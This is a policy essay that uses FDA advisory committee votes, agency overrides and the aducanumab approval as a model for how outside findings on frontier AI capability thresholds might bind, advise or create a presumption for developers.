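# FDA Advisory Committee Votes and Agency Overrides as a Model for Outside Rulings on AI Capability Thresholds

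## What it means for an outside finding to bind, advise or create a presumption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Before some of its harder decisions, it puts a question to an advisory committee, a standing panel of outside experts that usually meets in public and votes. The FDA may then decide against the committee's vote. Governments and AI companies are now working out a similar division of labour for the most capable AI models. Someone outside the company tests a model, or reviews the company's own tests, and concludes that the model has become dangerous in some defined respect. It is unsettled whether that conclusion obliges the company to stop or is only advice for it to consider.

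### Frontier developers and their thresholds

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the state of the art. SB 53, California's 2025 AI transparency law, uses a measure that is easier to check, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

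A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, set in advance, that should trigger stronger safeguards or a pause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a developer's promise to take such a step when a model reaches the level an "if-then commitment". OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "High" level for hacking, which a model reaches by automating whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that one model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's, since the first concerns what the model can do and the second concerns the harm that would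 result. It also cites a 2025 comparison of twelve company safety policies by the evaluation group METR, which found that nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

The developer usually judges whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, describes the usual procedure. Company staff first test whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, they add protections and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors may confirm that work, test the model with their own methods, or lend expertise that the company lacks, but they do not replace the internal process. Under SB 53, a large developer still sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. It must publish how it defines and assesses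 those thresholds and how far outside evaluators took part, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

That gives the developer a conflict of interest. Suppose a company has promised to pause training once a model can do the work of the company's own researchers, and a new model comes close. A finding that the model has crossed the line would idle expensive hardware and give competitors time, while a finding that it has fallen just short would cause no immediate loss. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that a laboratory pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. They cite an estimate of up to $517 billion for the computing agreements that Anthropic alone entered in the eleven months to August 2026. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts a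 weaker or less checkable trigger, its rivals have a reason to match it.

A team hoping for a negative result can get one without lying, because threshold testing involves many small choices. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a model may respond quite differently to a slightly reworded prompt, a scoring method can carry an unnoticed bias, and a hacking exercise may measure puzzle-solving instead of real offensive skill. Outsiders are poorly placed to notice such problems, because companies often rely on proprietary internal tests. Brundage and colleagues describe the arrangement as companies "checking their own homework", and they note that developers who do let assessors in can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

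There is a case for letting developers judge whether their own systems have crossed a threshold. Their staff know the systems better than outsiders do, and much of the evidence is confidential for good reason, as Brundage and colleagues accept. Developers have also not always settled doubts in their own favour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold crossed. These announcements are evidence of candour, but weaker evidence of how the same companies would judge a close case in which candour meant stopping.

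### The finding and the decision

An external evaluator is a public or private body outside the developer that tests models or reviews the developer's risk assessment. Its threshold finding is a conclusion about whether the evidence shows that a given model has crossed a capability threshold. The finding is separate from the decision about whether to pause, add safeguards, release the model to a few customers, or carry on.

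In July 2026, an FDA panel considered deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The panel voted 9 to 3 that the company's results were not "substantial evidence" that the therapy works (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). This finding concerned the evidence, and the FDA still had to decide whether to approve the therapy. It refused in November, publicly stressing what it called serious data integrity violations by the company (Wu 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). A simple tally would correctly count this as a case where the agency's decision matched the panel's vote, but would omit much of the reason for the refusal.

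For an AI model, the finding might be that it can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. The decision draws on matters in which the evaluator may have no special competence, such as the model's value to its users or the competitive harm from delay. A question put to the evaluator can easily mix the two. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a concept of "marginal risk", which makes its assessment depend partly on what other developers are doing. An evaluator who has to say whether a model adds risk given what rivals have already released is making part of the decision, and the same model could pass in one month and fail in another without any change in what it can do.

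The separation matters because the argument for deferring to experts is much stronger for findings than for decisions. *The Parliament of the Experts* (Vermeule, 2009), a law review article on how agencies should use expert opinion, argues that an expert panel's vote is likely, on average, to beat an agency head's judgment on questions of fact, causation or prediction. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is such a question, but whether releasing it would leave the world better off is at least partly a question of values, which Vermeule's claim does not cover. Even for findings, the argument is somewhat weaker when applied to AI, because Vermeule writes about panels that vote, where individual errors have some chance of cancelling out, while an external evaluator may be one small organisation with one method.

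Some findings will also be much firmer than others. Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' wording into common numerical floors that an outsider could audit. They built a model of expected harm for cyberattacks, though its inputs were largely their own illustrative estimates. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. An evaluator ruling on a biological threshold today is therefore offering expert judgment, and a rule that treats that judgment as a measurement will eventually lead to an embarrassing mistake.

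### Three kinds of force

A binding finding is one that the decision-maker must act on. In countries with compulsory roadworthiness tests, a car with dangerously worn brakes has to stay off the road until someone repairs it, even if its owner thinks the brakes are fine. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. A finding like this binds in only one direction, since a "go" from one station is not enough to launch the rocket. An AI rule could work the same way. A finding that a model has crossed the capability threshold would stop its release, but the developer would still be free to withhold a model found not to have crossed it.

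A binding finding is attractive because nobody with money at stake can reargue the result. But the evaluator's mistakes also become binding, and discretion remains. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want outsiders to have a power to stop, concede that rules move discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. A developer that cannot override a finding has a strong reason to fight over the wording of the threshold instead.

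A decision-maker may disregard an advisory finding. FDA panel votes are advisory, so the agency could approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 after its panel had voted against it. Outside findings were also advisory under Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a line from that policy under which such findings "should also be incorporated into the final assessment, when available".

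How much weight advice carries depends heavily on who can see it. A company can ignore a private memo without consequence. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a body must follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so, so disregarding the advice has consequences, at least for its reputation. Rosenbacke and colleagues would still not call this control, which they define to include the capacity to prevent or interrupt an action while it still matters. They write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

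A presumptive finding takes effect unless someone overrides it on limited grounds, for stated reasons. Exam grades often work this way. A grade stands unless an appeal reveals a marking error, and the pupil's belief that the essay deserved better is not enough. As in the advisory case, an override is a decision contrary to the experts' finding or recommendation, but here whoever wants to depart from the finding has to justify doing so.

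The strength of a presumption depends almost entirely on the permitted grounds for overriding it. If a developer may override a finding whenever competition requires it, the presumption is effectively advice, whereas if the only ground is a clerical error, the finding is close to binding. Some systems also allow a return for reconsideration, in which a decision-maker who doubts the finding sends it back to the experts with questions or new evidence instead of accepting or rejecting it.

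### Questions to put to each case

Two arrangements can both be called "advisory" and work quite differently. Seven questions show the differences and apply to both medicines agencies and AI companies.

1. Who picks the experts? Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Independence is only part of it, because a panel can also lack the right people. In May 2025 an FDA cancer-drug panel met in what an agency insider called "absolute chaos". As BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* recounts, a hiring freeze had kept the agency from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases under discussion.

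2. Who frames the question? The deramiocel panel voted on "substantial evidence"; a vote on whether desperate patients should have the choice might have gone differently. With AI thresholds the developer usually writes the question, and it can rewrite it.

3. Who may override the finding? Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish a map of who holds each power to stop, who can override it, and which body must hear of the override. A named person is easier to question afterwards than a committee.

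4. On what grounds? Disagreeing with the experts about the evidence is one thing. Accepting their reading of it and proceeding for some other reason is another, and a rule can allow either without the other.

5. Must the decision-maker publish reasons, and when? Reasons that come out before the act can still change it. SB 53 is looser on a neighbouring point: a large developer that materially changes its safety framework, thresholds included, has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

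6. Who reviews the override? It might be a court, a legislature, the company's own board, or nobody. Vermeule asks whether judges should limit an agency's freedom to depart from expert consensus, a question that presupposes a judge with jurisdiction. A private company overriding a private evaluator may never meet one.

7. What happens on silence? Experts and decision-makers both miss deadlines, and the default on silence settles who gains from delay. In drug regulation the default favours caution. Fidler gave August 22 as the date by which the FDA was due to decide on deramiocel; the refusal came in November, and in the meantime the company could not sell the therapy. Under SB 53 a developer may release a model on the day it publishes the required report, whether or not any outsider has finished looking at it.

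The FDA is the natural first comparison because its advisory panels vote in public, their votes do not bind the agency, and anyone can later count how often the agency went the other way. Few other expert bodies leave so clear a record of both finding and decision. Despite its long history, the practice has recently become less secure. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that the agency's drugs chief said in September 2025 that it "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. The panels resumed on April 30, 2026, after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*.

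## How FDA advisory committees work and how often the agency follows them

The FDA has 31 standing advisory committees, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say* ("adcomm" is industry shorthand for a committee or its meeting). Congress told the agency to set up expert panels on drugs but left the decisions with the agency. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, the FDA commissioner has "sole discretion" over the action to take on any matter a committee considers.

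### From the choice to convene to the vote

The FDA chooses whether to consult a committee about a medicine. Since 2007, it has had to account for that choice only when approving a drug with a new active ingredient. Under the U.S. Code (2020), it must either refer the drug to a committee before approval or summarise in the approval letter why it did not. This comply-or-explain rule for seeking advice does not cover drugs that the agency refuses, and a short paragraph in the letter satisfies it.

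The same statute sets out who sits on a drug panel. At least two members must have expertise in the disease in question. One member represents consumers, and another represents the drug industry but not a company with a direct stake in the matter. Full-time federal employees who administer drug law cannot vote. Scientific, trade and consumer organisations may nominate people, but the agency makes the appointments. In April 2025, then-commissioner Marty Makary announced limits on drug-company employees serving as members, BioSpace reported.

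Specialists in a disease have often worked with the companies that make treatments for it, so a strict ban on conflicts of interest could leave a panel without enough expertise. Until 2007, the statute barred members from voting on matters where they or their immediate family could gain financially. The agency could waive the bar, with public disclosure, if the panel needed the member's expertise, but not if the member's own scientific work was at issue. A 2007 law replaced that rule and capped the number of members with conflicts. Congress lifted the cap in 2012, and conflicts remained uncommon afterwards, according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but* (2019). FDA's *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents* lists 2014 guidance on publicly disclosing members' financial interests and waivers.

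Members receive briefing documents before they meet, and agency staff can use these to raise doubts, but panels evidently do not just repeat the staff's views. In June 2026 a panel was about to consider a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had refused to review earlier in the year. Two days before the meeting, staff papers highlighted shortcomings in the company's data (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*). The panel still backed the vaccine unanimously (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

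Most meetings also include a public hearing. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* describes a study by Leah Rand and colleagues of 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023 where committees voted on new drugs or new uses of existing drugs. Members of the public gave 1,481 testimonies at 155 of these meetings, and most speakers favoured approval. Patients and family members were the largest group of speakers, at 48 percent.

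The FDA normally writes the question that a committee votes on. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) advises using few qualifiers and avoiding leading wording and double negatives. A chair who wants to add a question must first check with agency officials. The wording can determine what a "no" vote means. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) describes how panels on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib voted that approval should wait for further trial results, without calling the drugs failures. The FDA approved both before the results arrived.

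Members then vote simultaneously. The 2008 guidance recommends this because people who vote in turn may follow those before them, perhaps without noticing, and because a remark made partway through the vote can change how later voters understand the question. The guidance rejects secret ballots because the agency wants to attach each opinion to a named expert. Someone reads the names and votes into the public record, and members may then explain their votes. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that in February 2024 officials defended voting, which has had critics, by arguing that it makes a committee's deliberations clearer.

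### The reasons the FDA owes after a vote

Within 90 days of a panel's recommendation, the responsible official must review it and tell the affected parties either the final decision or why there is none yet. The official must also document the final decision and the reasons for it. The decision on deramiocel, the Duchenne cell therapy, came almost four months after the vote, which the law permits as long as the official tells the company the reason for the delay.

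The U.S. Code does not require this rationale to address the panel's advice. Its publication rules are more detailed, but they mostly concern disagreement inside the agency. Within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must publish its review file, which must describe disagreements within the review team and with the company, and how the agency resolved them. A director who disagrees with the staff's summary review must write a separate review. The rules do not list a contrary committee vote among the items the file must cover. On paper, an official therefore has a more definite duty to explain overruling the agency's own staff than overruling the outside experts.

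The 30-day rule applies only after an approval, so it does not require a comparable public file when the FDA refuses a drug that its panel supported. Wu noted that the public statement about deramiocel was unusual. The agency has to record its reasons for a decision but does not have to reply to the panel.

### How often the agency follows the vote

Daval and colleagues examined the minutes of 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021, counting two drugs discussed on one day as two meetings. They compared each majority vote with what the FDA later did, which they determined from drug labels, the agency's approvals database and press releases. At 82 meetings, the committee did not vote on a regulatory action. After excluding ties, votes replaced by later ones, and a few cases they could not classify, they had 298 votes to compare. The FDA's action matched 262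 of them, or 88%.

Most of these votes concerned the first approval of a new drug. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 142 of the 147 drugs that received a positive vote and 20 of the 60 that received a negative one. The median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA agreed with its panel in 78% of them. In three-quarters of the disagreements, the FDA was stricter than its panel. Daval and colleagues found the reverse for new drugs, where 20 of the 25 disagreements were approvals after a negative vote.

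The two results conflict mainly because the researchers tracked FDA decisions over different periods. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done within a year of the vote. Daval and colleagues followed each drug until November 2022, which was more than twelve years for the oldest votes. They also recorded each drug's status after one year, which allows a direct comparison.

| Study and cut-off | Votes compared | FDA stricter than panel | FDA more lenient | Agreement |
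|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all votes, one year | 376 | 62 | 21 | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs, one year | 215 | 22 | 8 | 86% |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs, to November 2022 | 207 | 5 | 20 | 88% |

After one year, the FDA was the stricter party in 22 of the 30 disagreements over new drugs (73%), almost the same share that Zhang and colleagues found. The agency later approved most of the drugs it had held back, along with some that panels had voted against, which made it the more lenient party in most disagreements. The 2019 sample shifted in the same direction. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) reported that, of 48 new products the FDA had not approved in the first year despite a favourable vote, 29 later won approval.

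One year is the better cut-off for counting overrides. Daval and colleagues acknowledge that many of the late approvals may rest on evidence that did not exist when the panel voted, and an agency that waits for better data before approving has not clearly rejected the panel's advice. For example, a panel on a new breast-cancer use of pembrolizumab voted to defer the decision until more trial results came in, and the FDA waited for those results before approving the use. This would be counted as a disagreement in a tally that ignored the dates.

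The choice of date also weakens a critical reading of the 2023 figures. In a commentary quoted in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023), the health-policy researcher Genevieve Kanter argued from the gap between 97% and 67% that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs". But there was no such gap after one year, when the agency had followed 85% of the positive votes on new drugs and 88% of the negative ones. Kanter may still be right about the agency's attitude in the longer run, but the figures are equally consistent with companies coming back with better trials.

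The cut-off explains much less of the difference in the overall rate, since 86% and 78% are both one-year figures. Part of the remaining difference arises because Zhang and colleagues included medical devices, while Daval and colleagues covered only drugs. In the earlier study, the FDA also departed from 13 of 27 votes on safety measures, such as adding a warning to a label, but removing those votes raises agreement only to about 80%. Coding choices may explain some of the remaining gap. When a panel voted on several questions, Daval and colleagues counted one favourable answer as a positive vote, while Zhang and colleagues picked a single question for each meeting. Another study, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, treats every tied vote as a disagreement. Nobody seems to have worked out how much each choice matters. The consultancy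 3D Communications also found 86% agreement in drug and device decisions from 2017 to 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

When they disagreed, the FDA was usually more cautious than its panels on approvals but less cautious on safety measures, so "stricter" is a slightly misleading label for the first-year pattern. In 12 of the 13 safety disagreements, the FDA did not adopt a step that the panel wanted. The published breakdown implies that in about 73 of all 83 disagreements, the panel had urged a step that the FDA did not take within the year. According to BioWorld, Zhang attributes the FDA's caution on approvals to its ability to ask a company for more studies and wait, which a committee cannot do. On safety, Zhang suggested that the agency may be protecting its credibility.

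Delay keeps a drug off the market but does not usually hold back an AI model, so the same institutional habit in a developer would favour the riskier outcome.

The FDA was more likely to depart from a divided panel than from a nearly unanimous one (MedCity News, *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided*, 2019). Zhang and colleagues found no link between the FDA's disagreement with a panel and members' conflicts of interest, public speakers or media coverage. A "yes" or "no" from an AI evaluator would lack the information that a vote count gives, unless the evaluator also had to state how confident it was.

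### Why agreement does not measure influence

The FDA could often agree with its panels even if their votes had no influence, because both look at largely the same trials and will probably both favour a drug that plainly works. Daval and colleagues accept that the panels may often persuade the FDA, but they also consider that members may be predicting the agency's decision, or that the agency may arrange the meeting to favour a decision it already wants.

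An agency's choice of which cases to send to a panel can change the agreement rate by itself. Suppose an agency ignores its panels completely and has 100 applications, 80 obvious and 20 hard. If it sends all 100 to a panel, the two will agree on the 80 obvious ones and, by chance, on about half of the hard ones, for an agreement rate of about 90%. If it sends only the 20 hard ones, the rate falls to about 50%. A real agency's rate reflects both how much it defers to its panels and which drugs it sends them, and the published counts do not show how much each contributes.

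A better test would record the agency's provisional view before the vote and count how often that view changed afterwards. The briefing documents give some indication of that view, but they list weaknesses in the data without stating a provisional decision. Individual cases are also hard to interpret. pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026) presents the deramiocel refusal as the agency following its panel, but the FDA might have refused the therapy even after a favourable vote.

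### The power not to ask

The agreement studies cover only drugs that the FDA chose to send to a committee, and by 2021 it sent very few. Committees had reviewed 55% of the drugs the agency approved in 2010 but only 6% of those it approved in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. The decline was not quite steady, since Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, gives 59% for 2011. *More transparency might bolster trust in FDA advisory committees* reports that 114 of the 482 drugs newly approved over the whole period went through a committee first, so the FDA had no vote to follow or override for the other 368.

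Daval and colleagues found that the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, while the rate at which the FDA followed the votes stayed fairly stable. They mention the cost of preparing a meeting, a greater reliance on internal review, and the pandemic as possible reasons for the decline, though they doubt that the pandemic explains much because panels could meet online. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, takes the decline as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. That is plausible, but the counts alone are not enough to establish the agency's motive.

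Throughout this decline, the FDA had a duty to refer a new drug to an advisory committee or explain why it did not, but that duty evidently did not prevent the decline. The explanation takes the agency very little effort, and the statute sets no standard for a good enough reason.

The FDA can ask a committee to vote again after a negative vote, but its record on new drugs suggests that it seldom does, even when new evidence has made the first vote out of date. By November 2022 it had approved 26 new drugs that had at first received a negative vote. Only six of them had gone back to a committee, which in every case changed its vote to a positive one. The FDA also did not reconvene its vaccine committee before it authorised a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, a step the committee had declined to endorse a few months earlier.

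An AI developer that could choose which models to submit to an external evaluator, and when, would have the same power. It could follow every finding and still withhold its most worrying model from the evaluator.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, FDA drugs chief George Tidmarsh wanted to get away from panels on individual drugs. He called them redundant and a lot of work for the agency and the companies, according to BioSpace. He appeared to retreat from this in a later interview and resigned in early November. In January 2026, the investment bank Jefferies nevertheless described the change as an agency decision to phase out such meetings.

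Jefferies also calculated that the FDA went against its panels in three of seven cases in 2025, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. The increase is suggestive, but the sample is small. If the chance of disagreement had still been 16% in each case, three or more disagreements in seven cases would occur about one year in eleven. The bank also evidently defines a meeting more narrowly than Daval and colleagues, since it counts five for 2020 and they count 18. Its 57% agreement rate for 2025 is therefore not comparable with their 88%.

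During the same summer the agency tried out invited "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and another on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics called them one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, head of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, told BioSpace that the organisers did not seem to want "any real difference of opinion". FDA regulations, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, allow meetings of this kind. A group does not count as an advisory committee if the agency convenes it ad hoc to discuss a matter of current interest, with no continuing function and no substantial special preparation. The committee rules on membership and procedure then do not apply. An agency can therefore easily give the appearance of taking outside advice without risking a hostile vote.

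Outside experts are not always the cautious party. After the panels resumed in 2026, the FDA brought them the Moderna vaccine, deramiocel and, in July, several peptides (short chains of amino acids). It asked whether compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, should have wider freedom to use the peptides. The panel narrowly backed four of them despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial, according to Fidler (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. The vote on two of the four was 8 to 6 with one abstention, RAPS reported in *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* (2026). Fidler described the result as a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

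The agency's leadership has changed again. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reported on December 1 that some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. As acting commissioner, Brenner can convene more or fewer advisory panels without changing any rule.

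## Aducanumab: approval after a panel voted against it

In November 2020 an FDA panel judged the evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab inadequate, and in June 2021 the FDA approved it. The agency accepted that the trials had failed to establish a benefit to patients, but approved the drug on a ground that it had not put to the panel. The case would count as one override in a tally of votes and decisions, even though the FDA did not reject the panel's finding.

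### Two identical trials with different results

Aducanumab is an antibody, given by monthly infusion, that clears amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design, EMERGE (Study 302) and ENGAGE (Study 301). *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* (Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni, 2021), a defence of the approval by three FDA officials, reports that EMERGE enrolled 1,638 people and ENGAGE enrolled 1,647. The participants had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and scans had found amyloid in their brains. Each received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The main measure was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale that rates memory, judgment and ability to manage daily life.

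In December 2018 an interim analysis of about half the participants suggested that neither of the two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, was likely to succeed, and Biogen stopped both in March 2019. The analysis pooled the trials and assumed the drug would work about equally well in each. Data that arrived between the analysis and the halt undermined that assumption. In EMERGE, people on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than people on the placebo, a 23% slowing according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. In ENGAGE, the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group, though chance could easily explain the difference.

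Biogen attributed the conflict to dosing. About two-thirds of the participants carried APOE4, a gene variant that makes the drug more likely to cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain that show up on scans. The original protocol therefore set a lower maximum dose for carriers. Biogen later raised the limit, but ENGAGE was further along in enrolment by then, so fewer of its carriers received the full dose for long. ENGAGE participants who did seemed to fare about as well as their counterparts in EMERGE. But this comparison was not randomized, and patients who stay on a full dose for months may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how fast they decline.

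Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, thought instead that the drug might have looked effective in EMERGE only because the placebo group happened to do badly. After Biogen raised the dose limit, the average decline barely changed among high-dose patients but went from 1.51 to 1.75 points in the placebo group. People without the gene variant had access to the full dose from the start and still did no better than placebo. Massie also worried that the side effect, which about a third of the high-dose group had, could reveal to patients and doctors who was getting the real drug and so influence the ratings. Biogen replied that the result held up without the ratings made after the side effect appeared, but Massie thought this correction insufficient because it left the groups unbalanced.

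### How the FDA worked with Biogen

The FDA's clinical reviewers read the same data much more favourably. Billy Dunn, who ran the agency's Office of Neuroscience, thought EMERGE might be "a home run", according to an internal FDA review. The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce later published that review, along with minutes of several meetings, in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). Aduhelm was the drug's brand name.

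In June 2019, three months after Biogen stopped the trials, FDA officials met the company and set out five possible conclusions. The drug might be ineffective. It might deserve full approval, either because ENGAGE supported EMERGE or because there was good reason to dismiss ENGAGE. It might qualify for accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant to a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate measure, such as a scan or laboratory result, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Or Biogen might need to run another trial. The agency and the company then formed a joint working group to find out which conclusion the data supported.

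*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Oversight and Reform Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over the following year. The true number is unknown because the FDA did not keep a full record. Biogen took the minutes of the working meetings and emailed them to the agency.

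In a September 2019 talk, Massie told colleagues in the statistics office that the evidence did not meet the legal standard, but the clinical team did not attend. Around October, the neurology staff stopped inviting the statisticians to the working group. That month, the FDA told Biogen that full approval looked like the most appropriate path. According to the statistics team, when Biogen formally applied in July 2020, Dunn told the statisticians to concentrate on EMERGE and said they did not need to review ENGAGE. They reviewed both anyway.

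The FDA's close contact with Biogen was defensible, because agency policy encourages staff to advise companies and two halted trials with opposite results were unusual enough to need explaining. The internal review found the contacts before Biogen's application appropriate, although the extent of the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". The House committees objected that the FDA had agreed to collaborate before anyone had done the analyses that might have justified Dunn's optimism. The more serious problem was that the same office spent a year working through the data with Biogen, took the lead in briefing the panel, and had the authority to sign the decision.

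### The joint briefing document

An FDA panel normally receives one briefing document from the agency and another from the company. For aducanumab, the Office of Neuroscience and Biogen wrote a joint document. The FDA's cancer office had done this nine times, but Biogen described it in a slide presentation as a first for the neurology division. The cancer office told the internal reviewers that it would hesitate to use a joint document when FDA staff disagreed among themselves.

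Biogen could see drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments and adjust its own sections in response. On October 9, 2020, FDA staff asked the company to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into Biogen's part of the text, and the final version reflects that change. Panel members could not have known that an argument under the company's name came from the regulator.

The statisticians first saw the document two or three days before their comments were due. Their own review, which contradicted much of the main text, became the second appendix and began on page 246. The agency began an internal review in response to complaints from Public Citizen (2020), which argued that the collaboration had "dangerously compromised" the independence of FDA staff. The internal review concluded that a joint document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance". That conclusion is dated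 May 30, 2021, more than six months after the panel had used the document and eight days before the approval.

The slanted briefing did not produce a favourable vote. Alzforum reported that members had read Massie's appendix and referred to it repeatedly during the meeting. They also complained that the FDA and Biogen presenters had used up time without answering their questions. The panel could resist the briefing only because the package included the dissenting review. If the neurology office had settled its dispute with the statisticians privately and sent the panel an agreed text, the vote might have been closer.

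### The four votes of November 6, 2020

Eleven members voted, and each could answer yes, no or uncertain. The questions below are condensed from FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), and the counts come from Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* (2020).

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
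| Does PRIME, a small early trial, provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of all this, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The first question asked the panel to ignore the failed trial, and *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease* (Craven, 2021) reports that members objected to the question. Even with that trial set aside, only one member found the evidence strong. The second question concerned a 197-person trial designed mainly to test safety. Massie had calculated that its result was no longer statistically significant once he excluded participants who had started other Alzheimer's medicines during the trial.

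The third vote was the most favourable and the closest to the FDA's later grounds for approving the drug, but it does not settle whether those grounds were sound. The question covered amyloid, tau (another protein associated with the disease) and markers of nerve damage, so a member who was sure that the drug cleared amyloid plaque could still have answered "uncertain". The question also left out whether clearing plaque helps patients. Members were split on that point in discussion, according to Craven, and Dunn had told them that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

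The FDA asked the panel four questions about the evidence, but did not ask whether it should approve the drug. News reports commonly described the meeting as a vote against approval, which was the obvious implication of the panel's fourth answer under the usual standard.

### From the vote to the approval

In March and April 2021 the Office of Neuroscience took the case to an internal council of senior FDA officials. Most of them agreed with the panel. They considered EMERGE positive and ENGAGE negative, found the evidence insufficient for standard approval, and recommended a third trial. One member pointed out that a mistaken approval could put millions of people on an ineffective or harmful drug. Another senior official suggested accelerated approval, but according to the minutes in the House committees' documents, the council did not discuss it further because nobody had presented that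 option.

The council met for the second time on April 7. On April 26 the head of the FDA's drug centre, Patrizia Cavazzoni, held a briefing at which senior officials backed accelerated approval. The director of the statistics office dissented, considering the evidence too weak for any type of approval. Two days later, officials told Biogen about the new route. The FDA announced the approval on June 7 without consulting the panel again. The House committees noted that the FDA had not consulted any expert group, inside or outside the agency, about accelerated approval.

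Public Citizen later accused Dunn of deliberately misleading the panel by denying in November that amyloid would serve as a surrogate. The published record gives this charge little support. Dunn knew that accelerated approval was possible, since it had been an option since 2019. But by the time of the meeting the neurology office was pursuing full approval, and the House investigators found no sign that the FDA seriously considered accelerated approval until after April 7. Dunn's statement was probably true when he made it, but it still steered the panel away from the question on which the approval came to depend.

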